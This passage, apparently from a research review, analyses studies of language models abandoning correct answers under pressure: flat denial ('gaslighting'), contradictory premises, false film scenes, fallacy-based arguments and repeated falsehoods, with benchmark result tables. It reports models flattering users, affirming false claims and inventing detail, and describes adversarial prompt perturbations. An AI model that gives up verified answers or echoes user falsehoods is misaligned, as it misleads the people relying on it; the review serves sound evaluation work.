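Au and Noronha compared the judge with a human annotator on 152 replies. The two agreed on whether the model had capitulated at all 77.6% of the time (kappa 0.514). Two humans who graded the same 30 replies agreed 70.0% of the time (kappa 0.395), and the judge's kappa with each of them on those replies was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge therefore agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, but people also found these replies hard to grade, and 30 is a small sample.

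The human graded 59 replies as held, and the judge called 22 of them capitulations. The human graded another 93 as capitulations, and the judge missed only 12 of those. This suggests that the judge is more likely to report capitulation wrongly than to miss it, but these proportions can't be used to correct the table, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include a mix of outcomes.

Full capitulation is no more reliable as a measure. The human found 26 cases and the judge found 22, but they agreed on only 10. The low rates of full capitulation are probably roughly right, but the ranking of models by that rate could easily change with a different judge.

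Rewording an item can also change a model's verdict. Au and Noronha wrote two paraphrases of each item and tested four models on the original and both paraphrases. Each model gave the same verdict on all three versions for only 56.7% to 65.3% of items.

### Recovery over several turns

The same four models ranked differently in the longer conversations. The first two columns below give the percentage of replies with partial or full capitulation, measured against layer 0. The last two give the percentage that improved or got worse between layers 1 and 2.

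| Model | After one message | After four turns | Recovered | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.6 | 42.6 | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.2 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8 | 33.0 | 47.0 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 66.0 | 20.8 | 50.9 | 5.3 |

Mistral Small's capitulation rate fell from about two thirds of items to about a fifth, making it the most resistant of the four models. Nemotron fell from most resistant to third. It seems to have recovered about half of the few positions it lost to the first message, a share similar to Qwen's, while Mistral Small recovered about three quarters. Nemotron's main weakness was later abandoning positions it had held against the first message.

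Oddly, more pressure helped three of the four models, which the design may partly explain. In layer 2, the model states its own position before it sees any argument. Gemma held its position more firmly when it could see its own answer, and the same may be true here. The questions also differ. In the published example, the layer 1 question is whether the argument changes the model's position, while the later question is whether the model should revise that position "entirely". A model whose confidence had dropped slightly could accurately answer yes to the first and no to the second.

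The results for Nemotron and Qwen, which recovered poorly, also come from a later set of runs than those for Llama and Mistral Small, which recovered well. The difference in recovery may therefore be partly due to the set-up.

### Do the four types have separate effects?

Au and Noronha say that the four types produce statistically separable patterns. In the single-message test, only DeepSeek V3.1's results support this. The model capitulated on 17 of the 22 authority items (77.3%) and on 30.4% to 39.1% of the items in each of the other types (p = 0.0068).

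But DeepSeek's result came from one of eight tests. If the types made no difference to any model, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one of eight independent tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by lowering the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, which DeepSeek's result narrowly misses. The correction is strict, so this is no reason to dismiss the result, and a gap of about 40 points would matter if it held up. But the claim about types in general rests on one borderline result from one model.

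The other models do not show the same pattern. Destabilisation was the most effective type against four configurations, authority inversion against two, and nullification and identity dissolution against one each. Averaged over all eight configurations, the rates for the four types range only from 44.9% to 55.7%. However, with 22 or 23 items per type, the test could detect only large differences, so smaller ones may exist.

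The longer conversations give some further support, with p-values of 0.009 for Qwen and 0.014 for Llama. Those tests treat 270 items as independent, but they are 90 items in three wordings each. If rewording never affected the outcome, there would be only 90 separate observations and Qwen's p-value would be about 0.28. Qwen's true p-value lies between those two figures. Au and Noronha also point out that some countermeasures work better against some types than others, but they measured this on only a few small models. For now, the four types are useful mainly for making sure that a test covers different kinds of doubt.

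### When a hedge is the right reply

Many of these arguments come from serious philosophers, and some deserve a cautious answer. One ethics item challenges a position on medical deception with J. L. Mackie's error theory, the view that all moral claims are false. A model that becomes more tentative after hearing it might be responding reasonably. Hedging is even easier to justify when an item concerns the model's own nature, because a confident first answer about having stable values may have been less accurate. Even the items labelled as factual cover subjects such as Anselm's ontological argument and mathematical understanding as a spiritual practice. Au and Noronha accept that their scoring combines hedging with a change of position and that the two should be separate.

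One answer is that a model trained on a great deal of philosophy has already encountered Pyrrho's argument, so any hedge it justifies belonged in the layer 0 reply. This answer is good but incomplete, because Bayes' rule assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. No model has done that, so an argument can contain something it had missed. That seems unlikely for the familiar claim that nothing is certain and more plausible for an unusual argument about a particular position.

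It would also help to ask an unrelated question after each argument to check whether the model's doubt spreads, which PPT-Bench does not do. Someone who accepts that no claim deserves confidence should become less sure that Paris is in France. If a model hedges only about the position under attack, it has treated an argument against all beliefs as evidence against that position in particular.

A hedge's effect on the advice also matters. One safety item uses Descartes' doubt to challenge a position on preventing violence. A model can grant that the senses sometimes deceive us and still say that a threat needs reporting. If it stops recommending the report, the doubt has done harm, even if the philosophy sounds reasonable.

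Trying to eliminate hedges could also make a model too stubborn. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct, so Opus also rejected many correct ones.

### Attacks on stated confidence

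Developers often ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, and an attacker can target that number instead of the answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to questions and kept those that lowered the model's stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old, on questions about general knowledge, medicine and law. Replacing words with synonyms cut stated confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points and changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct. Random word substitutions, swaps and deletions cut confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of the correct answers.

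The altered wording in these attacks contains no argument, so they are not reasoning-based. They are still relevant because they show that a model's stated confidence can be only loosely tied to its answer. The attacks were not designed to produce wrong answers, yet they changed many answers while barely moving the average confidence. Some of the answer changes may have been reasonable, since deleting a word can alter a question's meaning.

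Obadinma and Zhu also report that their attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. That figure needs some caution because, in one of the conditions that reached 100%, the percentages for the other attacks are 14.3, 28.6 and 85.7, which would fit a total of just seven correct answers. Another attack in the paper, which is closer to amplifying doubt, adds a string of words to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), starting from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. Most of the defences the researchers tried were ineffective or made things worse.

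### Uncertainty estimates for reasoning models

Lowering a model's confidence isn't always harmful, because the model may already have been too confident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler et al., 2026) tries to improve calibration in four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper borrows ways of altering prompts from jailbreak research, but it applies them only to harmless questions and isn't an attack. It uses the spread of the resulting answers to estimate how uncertain the model is.

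The four models were overconfident. In 36 comparisons, asking them to state their confidence was never significantly better than asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed. On average, it increased calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) by 8.6%. The most effective alteration, which split each question into pieces for the model to reassemble, reduced that error by 15.8% without a significant loss of accuracy. The models' answers became more varied even though they had been given no reason for doubt. Biéchy and colleagues also tested the alterations on easy mathematics problems, where high confidence was justified. There, unlike random noise, the alterations did not significantly worsen accuracy or calibration.

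If a model is overconfident, its confidence scores can't be relied on to show that an attack is working. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, reasoning models' confidence scores clustered around 93–95% whether or not the answer was correct, although the correct answers with the lowest scores were still the most likely to change under attack. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that a misleading conclusion planted on a web page cut one model's accuracy from 94.79% to 36.81%, while its average confidence was still 83.37%.

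### Asking a model to rate its certainty

In January 2026, Huang, Kwak and An reported in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that models can become easier to persuade when they reflect on how sure they are, whereas people tend to become harder to persuade. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then tried to talk them out of their answers over up to four turns. In a second version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer.

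Asking for a rating lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Average resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant model without ratings. Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant in all 21 conditions.

The effect was far from universal. Llama 3.2-3B became more resistant in all three subjects, and Mistral 7B in two. These were the two weakest models at the start. Llama 3.2-3B had resisted only 3.5% of the time on average, so its score could hardly have fallen. That can't explain all the exceptions, because Mistral's resistance on general knowledge rose by 36.3 points from 8.9%. None of the six models was a frontier model even when the study appeared, so the result may not hold for current frontier models.

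Huang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the drop. Giving a rating may bring out otherwise hidden uncertainty. The ratings may be only loosely connected to whatever keeps a model's answer stable, so producing them doesn't make the answer more stable. Or the extra task may simply interfere with the original one. The ratings do carry some information. For answers that eventually changed, they started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each round of persuasion. Asking the models for an unrelated rating, such as how difficult the question was to read, would help show whether the harm comes from thinking about certainty or just from having a second task.

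## Contradiction

A model can accept a sceptic's general point and still answer that 97 is prime, but it would contradict itself if it also accepted that 97 isn't prime. An attacker can create such a contradiction by flatly denying the model's answer, asking a question whose premises conflict, or leading the model to contradict something it said earlier.

### Why anything follows from a contradiction

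In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a model accepts both that 97 is prime and that 97 is not prime. From "97 is prime" it can infer "97 is prime or the Moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But the model also accepts that 97 is not prime, so it can conclude that the other part is true and the Moon is made of cheese. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. By the usual definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false while its premises are all true. Contradictory premises are never all true, so any argument from them is valid, whatever its conclusion.

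In the experiments below, models give way on the disputed point and usually offer a specific new answer with reasons for it. A model that reasoned by explosion would instead accept any claim, including one about the Moon, and would be just as ready to conclude that 97 is prime as that it is composite. The models are probably not deriving consequences from the contradiction, but continuing a conversation in which somebody has objected, and people often concede in such conversations.

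When two premises conflict, the fact that a conclusion follows from them is no reason to believe it. The only way to decide which premise to give up is to compare the evidence for each.

### Flat denial

Sometimes a user tells the model that its answer is wrong without giving a reason. If users do this more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right, the denial is some evidence of an error, and a model that can't check its answer should become less confident in it.

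Usually, though, a model can check its answer by redoing a calculation or looking at a chart again. If the answer holds up, the model should keep it. It is a mistake to treat the denial as proof that the answer was wrong and look for a different one.

*Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests flat denial on OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, three reasoning models that have since been superseded. The paper uses "gaslighting" to mean confidently telling a model that its correct answer is wrong. The questions came with images and were taken from three existing sets: university exam questions (MMMU), mathematical problems with plots, figures or tables (MathVista), and questions about charts from scientific papers (CharXiv). Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that it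 was wrong and asked it to check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the denial.

| Model | MMMU | MathVista | CharXiv | Average | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.4 → 52.1 | 77.1 → 54.1 | 65.2 → 36.7 | 73.2 → 47.6 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4 → 41.3 | 71.4 → 52.1 | 62.7 → 29.8 | 67.8 → 41.1 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2 → 46.2 | 77.6 → 42.2 | 61.2 → 33.1 | 69.3 → 40.5 | 42% |

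Average accuracy fell by 25.6 to 28.8 percentage points. The last column divides each fall by the model's initial accuracy, which gives an approximate flip rate because the denials followed only correct answers. By that measure, the models changed more than a third of their correct answers.

Some of those answers would probably have changed after a neutral request to answer again, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one for comparison. They also didn't challenge wrong answers, so their results can't show whether the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as a model with good judgement would.

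The replies suggest that the models weren't simply finding real mistakes. In one geometry question, all three models first gave a radius of 5, then changed it to 4 after a simple denial and gave faulty reasoning for the new value. In another example, a model correctly counted four people wearing hats, then counted five when told it was wrong. The denials contained no information about either problem, so the models had to come up with the arguments against their own answers.

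Accuracy losses also varied by subject. On MMMU, o4-mini lost 37.3 points in technology and engineering but 16.6 in business. Zhu and colleagues infer that models are fragile where a question demands precision. But the models were also less accurate in technology and engineering before the denial, so more of their correct answers there may have been guesses.

Zhu and colleagues then used these results to build GaslightingBench-R, a benchmark of 1,025 questions. They scored each question by how many of the three models answered it correctly before the denial, minus how many were still correct afterwards, and prioritized questions with high scores. On this benchmark, the same three models lost more than 53 points on average.

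That larger figure is a poor measure of how often models give way, because the researchers chose questions on which models were especially vulnerable. If each of the three models had lost a third of its correct answers at random, all three would still have changed their answers on about 1 in 27 of the questions they had all got right. A benchmark made only of those questions would show a 100% loss. GaslightingBench-R could be useful for testing defences, but the original question sets give a better idea of how vulnerable these models were.

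### Fifteen models on climate facts

The November 2026 climate study by UNESCO and University College London provides more recent evidence on flat denial. It was presented at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, according to a UN News Service article republished by allAfrica (2026). The study covered up to 33 models in 13 languages, but the experiment that challenged correct answers included only 15.

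Press accounts of the main result conflict. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection, and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points overall. The IBTimes UK version is almost certainly right, because accuracy would have fallen by much more than 35 points if models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers.

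On this reading, the first objection, which offered no evidence, would have caused a drop of roughly 25 to 28 points. Everything after it, including the made-up evidence, would have added only another 6 or 7.

Accounts differ on who the researchers claimed to be when they first objected. According to Illingworth, they objected first and claimed expertise later. But according to a Russian article, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), they began by introducing themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics, which had no effect on accuracy until they started to object. If that is the right order, some of the "mild" first objections came from a supposed climate scientist, and a little deference would be easier to excuse. It would still be a mistake to agree with one of the test's false claims, that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver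 of climate change.

The climate report also doesn't give results by model. Illingworth notes that it lists all 33 models with their scores for climate knowledge, but names only two of the 15 in this experiment. One model could have lost a fifth of its correct answers while another lost half. Readers can't tell whether the strongest models resisted better than small ones, or how the chatbot they use behaved.

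Illingworth's own small test suggests that these differences could be large. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the climate claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five Illingworth had claimed to be a climate scientist. Unlike the models in the larger study, none of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, and ceasing to call a claim false is a less serious failure than endorsing it.

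Another result from the climate study may help explain why models accept fabricated evidence. When asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time, according to IBTimes UK. A model that often misjudges evidence will sometimes mistake a fabricated study for a real correction, even if it has no tendency to please the user.

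### Conflicting premises

A user can also put the contradiction into the question by stating, as in the earlier example, that 97 is prime and that every odd number above 90 is composite. If the user asks how many primes there are between 90 and 100, a sound reasoner would point out the conflict, work out which statement is false, and answer that there is one, 97. Sometimes the reasoner can't tell which statement is false. If a word problem gives a shop's sales as 40 in one line and 45 in another, the best reply is to mention the conflict and give the answer for each figure.

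A model given contradictory premises can fail by answering from one and ignoring the other without saying so. The reply looks complete, so the user may never learn that the question was faulty. The model can also get stuck between the premises, as in *RECUR*'s experiments, and use far more computation than the question needs. Contradictions between retrieved documents create the same problem, and the model must also decide which source to trust.

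Often the question states only one of the conflicting premises, and the model already knows the other. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested this with 1,000 popular films. They checked that a model knew each film, asked the model for its favourite character and scene, and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". If the model didn't confirm there was one, they said they meant an explicit reference. The researchers estimate that about 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler. For the rest, the question's premise was false.

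On average, the 12 models confirmed the scene for 40.9% of films after the first question and 53.3% after the second. GPT-5 reached 67.9% and DeepSeek Reasoner 77.3%. Even if DeepSeek Reasoner had correctly identified every real reference, most of its confirmations would still have been false. GPT models also sometimes added detail, and in one conversation a model described a nonexistent scene from *Good Will Hunting*.

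Claude Opus 4 confirmed only 9.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 7.1%. Dutta and colleagues treat this as strong resistance, which it is compared with the other models. But both figures are below 11.6%, so the Claude models probably denied some references that were there. The gap is small, so errors by the judge model could explain part of it. A better test would score films with and without a reference separately, because otherwise a model that always answered no would get a perfect score.

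Goals can conflict as well as facts. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that conflicting goals can also weaken the safety behaviour of reasoning models.

### Leading a model to contradict itself

An attacker can also use a model's own statements against it. Suppose a model says that 97 is prime, then carelessly agrees that every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The user points out that 97 leaves a remainder of 1, so by that rule it can't be prime. The argument is valid, and the model has contradicted itself. But it should withdraw the rule, which 5 and 13 both disprove, and keep its answer about 97, which it can verify by division. A model goes wrong if it puts consistency with its last statement ahead of the evidence for each statement. Sokol and colleagues' conversation about the Moon landings, described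 earlier, went wrong in much the same way.

The opposite failure is to agree with a statement that the model has already judged to be false. Dutta and colleagues built a three-step test for this called HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial), using the same 1,000 films and 1,000 novels:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each film or novel.
2. The model sees the four statements again without their labels and marks each as true, false or "I don't know".
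3. A user tells the model about two favourite scenes, which are the two false statements from step 1.

In step 3, the user talks as if the scenes were real but gives no argument and doesn't dispute anything, so the model has to correct the user without being asked. The table shows the results for films. Its middle column covers both true and false statements and leaves out "I don't know" answers.

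| Model | Own statements marked correctly in step 2 (%) | False scenes accepted in step 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 13.3 |
| Grok 4 | 97.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4 | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7 | 64.6 |

Models that could recognise a false statement didn't always reject it when it came from a user. Gemini recognised its own false statements about as well as Claude did but accepted far more of them from a user. It often praised the user's choice too. DeepSeek called a non-existent scene from *The Shawshank Redemption*, in which a prisoner hides in a laundry truck, "gut-wrenching". Results for novels were similar, though Claude did even better.

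Not every accepted scene involves self-contradiction, since the models had failed to mark some of these statements as false in step 2. But those errors can explain only a small part of the acceptances. Even if all of Gemini's mistakes in step 2 were on false statements, they would cover only about 11% of the false statements, and Gemini accepted 58.7%. Dutta and colleagues also report that most of the statements that misled a model were ones it had correctly marked as false.

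HAUNT has no independent record of what happens in each film, so a "false" scene might be real, in which case a model that accepts it has corrected an earlier error. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from giving way, but their data suggest that such corrections were uncommon. Claude agreed with Gemini's labels for 95.6% of Gemini's statements about films and with DeepSeek's labels for 91.1%. Even if every disagreement was over a "false" scene that was actually real, that would account for only about 9% of Gemini's false scenes and 18% of DeepSeek's. Both models accepted far more than that. The models could share some misconceptions, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

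The test may still exaggerate how easily a model contradicts itself within one conversation. Step 3 takes the false statements from a stored collection, so the model apparently isn't shown that it wrote them or marked them as false. In the earlier experiment, Gemma changed its answer much less often when its previous answer was visible. Repeating step 3 with the model's own verdicts in view would show whether it had failed to use its knowledge or had knowingly gone along with the user.

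How a user phrases the false claim also seems to matter a lot. GPT-5 accepted only 13.3% of its own false scenes but confirmed a Hitler reference in 67.9% of films, and Grok 4's figures were 11.2% and 39.3%. A false scene usually conflicts with something definite in the plot, such as a prisoner who escapes and is never caught, whereas a model would have to remember all of the dialogue to rule out a passing mention of Hitler. It could reply that it doesn't recall such a scene, but many of the models described one.

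## Circular argument and repetition

A careful model can detect a problem with contradictory premises because they can't all be true. Checking for contradictions can miss a circular argument, because its premises can be consistent and imply its conclusion without giving any reason to believe it.

### Why a valid argument can be worthless

An argument begs the question if one of its premises is the conclusion itself, a restatement of it, or a claim that nobody would have reason to accept without already accepting the conclusion. The argument "97 is composite because it is not prime" is trivially valid because its premise restates its conclusion.

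In a valid argument, the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. In the proof that 97 is prime, anyone can do the four divisions and be almost certain of the remainders without first deciding whether 97 is prime, so the conclusion is almost certain too. In the circular argument, a model that assigns a 5% probability to 97 being composite must also assign 5% to 97 not being prime, because the two statements mean the same thing. The argument then guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 5% probable, which was already the case before the argument was made.

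A circle can also run through several claims. Suppose a user says that 97 is composite because a table lists it as composite, and that the table is reliable because it gets numbers like 97 right. A separate reason to believe either claim would support the other. Without one, the circle is as consistent with both claims being false as with both being true. Adding more claims to the circle makes it harder to spot but doesn't make the argument any stronger. Checking the table against other numbers would help, because it brings in evidence from outside the circle.

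A valid argument isn't circular just because its premises imply its conclusion. The premises of the proof have support of their own, since someone with no opinion about 97 can still work out the remainders.

### How repetition can pass for evidence

People who argue in a circle rarely repeat their conclusion word for word. A user might say that 97 isn't prime, that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and that 97 coins can be laid out in several equal rows with more than one coin in each. These are three wordings of the same claim, and none of them names the divisor, though the last sounds like something the user has tried. A model that treats them as separate evidence makes the same mistake as a reader who sees one news agency report in three newspapers and concludes that three reporters confirmed the story.

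Repetition may also work without the model weighing any reasons. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) points out that each token a model generates depends on the conversation so far. In ordinary writing, a repeated claim is often one the writer accepts, so a model may simply continue as if the claim were accepted.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither of the main experiments on circularity and repetition distinguishes between them. A direct test would compare a circular argument in varied wording with a text of equal length that repeats the same claim verbatim.

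### Circular arguments in LoFa

Shen and colleagues report LoFa's results for circular reasoning separately from those for the other nine fallacies. To build the benchmark, they took 1,952 questions from four existing sets, each question with a checkable answer and a matching false claim. A retrieval program collected true facts from Wikipedia, and DeepSeek-R1 invented plausible pseudo-facts to support the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 then turned this material into arguments, each built on one assigned fallacy. It also checked whether each argument matched its label and rewrote any that failed. Its checks agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. Almost every question has ten three-part arguments, one for each fallacy, for a total of 19,492.

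Once a model has answered correctly and rejected the bare false claim, the attacker presents the three parts of the argument one at a time. The researchers repeat the multiple-choice question after each part. They stop if the model picks a wrong answer, but count "Don't know" as resistance.

The six models are now old: three sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the percentage of trials in which models resisted all three parts, averaged over the four question sets. These averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the paper's printed averages are wrong. For GPT-3.5 on circular reasoning, for example, the printed figure is 74.83%, but the four scores average 70.2%.

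| Fallacy | What the argument does | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Uses the conclusion as its own support | 84.2 | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the people who hold the correct view | 84.0 | 73.6 | 90.0 |
| Slippery slope | Predicts disaster if the correct view is accepted | 83.7 | 73.3 | 90.6 |
| Red herring | Changes the subject | 83.6 | 68.8 | 94.5 |
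| Hasty generalisation | Draws a general rule from a few cases | 81.4 | 66.5 | 94.1 |
| False cause | Asserts a causal link without good evidence | 80.0 | 66.7 | 92.6 |
| False dilemma | Pretends that there are only two options | 73.7 | 56.5 | 90.9 |
| Appeal to authority | Relies on an irrelevant or invented expert | 66.3 | 40.4 | 80.1 |
| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the correct view | 61.4 | 43.6 | 85.5 |
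| Equivocation | Shifts the meaning of a key word | 49.7 | 20.3 | 86.8 |

Circular reasoning was the least effective fallacy on average, although three others were within a percentage point of it. Larger Llama models resisted it more often, with rates of 77.3% for the smallest, 83.5% for the middle one and 93.0% for the largest. GPT-4 resisted it 88.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 92.6%. GPT-3.5 did worst, giving up a correct answer in about three out of ten trials.

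Some of those failures may have had little to do with circularity. The arguments could include invented facts, and the published example of a circular argument appeals to geological studies and expert agreement. A model that accepted this argument might have done so because of the supposed studies.

LoFa could also make models look better at resisting circular arguments than they are. The same published example twice uses the word "circular" about its own logic, which makes the flaw hard to miss. The checker had to recognise each fallacy, so blatant examples may have been more likely to pass than subtle ones.

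The wording of a circular argument seems to affect how well models resist it. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments in place of DeepSeek-R1, the smallest Llama model's resistance fell from 57.9% to 46.2% on one question set and from 77.1% to 66.7% on another. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 became slightly more resistant.

Repetition complicates the comparison between fallacies. In the published conversations, each part of an argument ends by restating the false claim, so the claim appears up to three more times whatever the fallacy. Shen and colleagues did not test repetition alone. Still, it would probably cause no more failures than the circular arguments did, unless those arguments made the model more resistant. The largest Llama model failed in 7% of trials with circular reasoning and 71% with equivocation, so equivocation must have had a large effect beyond that of repetition.

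Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist flawed reasoning better than distraction and distortion. Their results only partly support this, because they count ad hominem and red herring as distraction, and models resisted both about as well as they resisted circular reasoning. Equivocation, straw man and appeal to authority account for most of the difference.

### A look inside one small model

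Shen and colleagues also tried to see what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when an argument misleads it. The model has 32 layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction of the next token. Researchers can convert an earlier layer's output in the same way to estimate roughly which token the model would predict at that stage.

In two failures that Shen and colleagues illustrate, the tokens the model favoured up to layer 19 had nothing to do with the answer. Between layers 20 and 25, they included "None" and "neither". After that, the model favoured the wrong answer, with "Silicon" instead of oxygen as the most abundant element in the Earth's crust and "Brazil" instead of Qatar as host of the 2022 World Cup. Shen and colleagues call the middle stage a "cognitive void", in which the model can't reconcile the argument with its stored knowledge.

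In a third example, the model resisted the argument. "None" appeared again, but with lower probability, and the correct answer emerged at layer 29, compared with layer 23 without the argument.

Three examples are too few to establish a general pattern. The paper doesn't identify which fallacies misled the model in the two failures, so they may not have involved circular reasoning. The comparison prompt in the third example contained no argument, so any long, distracting passage might have caused the same delay. Earlier layers aren't trained to produce predictions directly, so their converted outputs are hard to interpret. Altering the model's activity in layers 20 to 25 and checking whether the answer changed would be a much stronger test.

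### The same claim, fifty times

An attacker can drop the rest of a circular argument and simply repeat its conclusion. Like repeatedly asking "Are you sure?", this adds no evidence if the attacker would have kept doing it whether the model was right or wrong.

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested the effect of repetition in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026. They wrote 100 false statements, from the obvious ("Cheese is green") to the more obscure, and sent each to a model 50 times in a single conversation. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the falsehood. According to Hedrih, the count of affirmations also included replies that rejected the statement but introduced another serious error, so the results may slightly overstate how often models agreed.

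GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. Later, in new conversations, the researchers showed each model its own mistaken replies to see whether it would correct them. The table combines the repetition results from Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu* with the correction rates from Inc. Russia. The middle column is calculated from the percentages.

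| Model | Replies affirming the falsehood (%) | Approximate number out of 5,000 | Corrected in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 615 | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 155 | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.4 | 70 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 50 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 45 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 25 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08 | 4 | None of 4 |

The high correction rates suggest that most of these models could answer correctly and that the earlier conversation had caused their errors. GPT-3.5's result is harder to interpret. It may have been unable to answer some of the questions, or its own fluent reply may have led it to repeat the error. Claude made only four errors, too few to judge its ability to correct itself.

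GPT-3.5's rise from 3 to 18 is the clearest sign that repetition had an effect, because the model and the statements stayed the same. Some of the rise could still have come from the length of the conversation. Repeating a neutral prompt 50 times before asking about the false statement would have helped to separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

Models were also about 1.4 times as likely to affirm a statement if it was obscure, which the researchers judged by how few Google results it returned. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations.

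In some conversations, GPT-3.5 alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement rather than failing gradually. The researchers call this "reverberation". The last answer a user received would then depend partly on when they stopped.

### Argument instead of repetition

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the 50 repetitions with 33 increasingly forceful prompts, which moved from mild disagreement to severe argument and then insults, and occasionally repeated the false statement. Most models did better than under repetition, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-3.5's affirmation rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini affirmed falsehoods in 0.1% of replies.

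The shorter conversation can't explain GPT-3.5's improvement, because its 2.6% affirmation rate is below even the 3% at the first prompt of the repetition experiment. Open hostility may have led it to defend its position more firmly. The rate may also be lower because many of the argumentative prompts didn't restate the false claim, so a model could reply to an insult without addressing it. Scoring only the replies to prompts that contained the claim would make the two experiments easier to compare.

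DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement with the user rose instead, from 1.0% under repetition to 22.2% under argument. But the University of Arizona's *Study*, a news article about the research, attributes the increase mostly to sarcastic replies that the annotators couldn't interpret reliably. A reply such as "Of course, and triangles have nine sides" literally agrees with the user but means the opposite. ScholarPeer reports that annotators agreed with one another least often on DeepSeek's replies. The model's true rate of agreement with the user could therefore be well below 22.2%.

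Sarcasm probably doesn't explain all of it, though. In Dutta and colleagues' tests with false film scenes, another DeepSeek model often accepted the user's claim and praised the scene, apparently in earnest. Those tests used gentle encouragement rather than hostility, so they show that DeepSeek models can be easy to sway, but not whether argument sways them more than repetition does.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be another exception. Centrum.cz reports that the model's rate rose to 3.5% under argument, but it also says the prompts included false citations and seemingly logical reasons, which doesn't match Hedrih's account.

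The researchers acknowledge that all seven models are out of date. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the same weaknesses went unfixed during the study's three years. The results don't clearly support that, because GPT-4o affirmed falsehoods far less often than GPT-3.5 under both kinds of pressure. In the more recent climate study, newer models lost many correct answers, but mostly at the first objection, so that study provides little evidence about the effect of repetition.

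### Loops inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning model can also get stuck in a loop without anyone arguing with it, which is the subject of *Circular Reasoning*. A looping model may never reach an answer, whereas a user who argues in a circle is pushing for a particular false one.

The paper introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems likely to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places. Others require the model to track many dependent steps, as in puzzles where speakers in a ring make statements about one another. The instructions forbid skipping steps.

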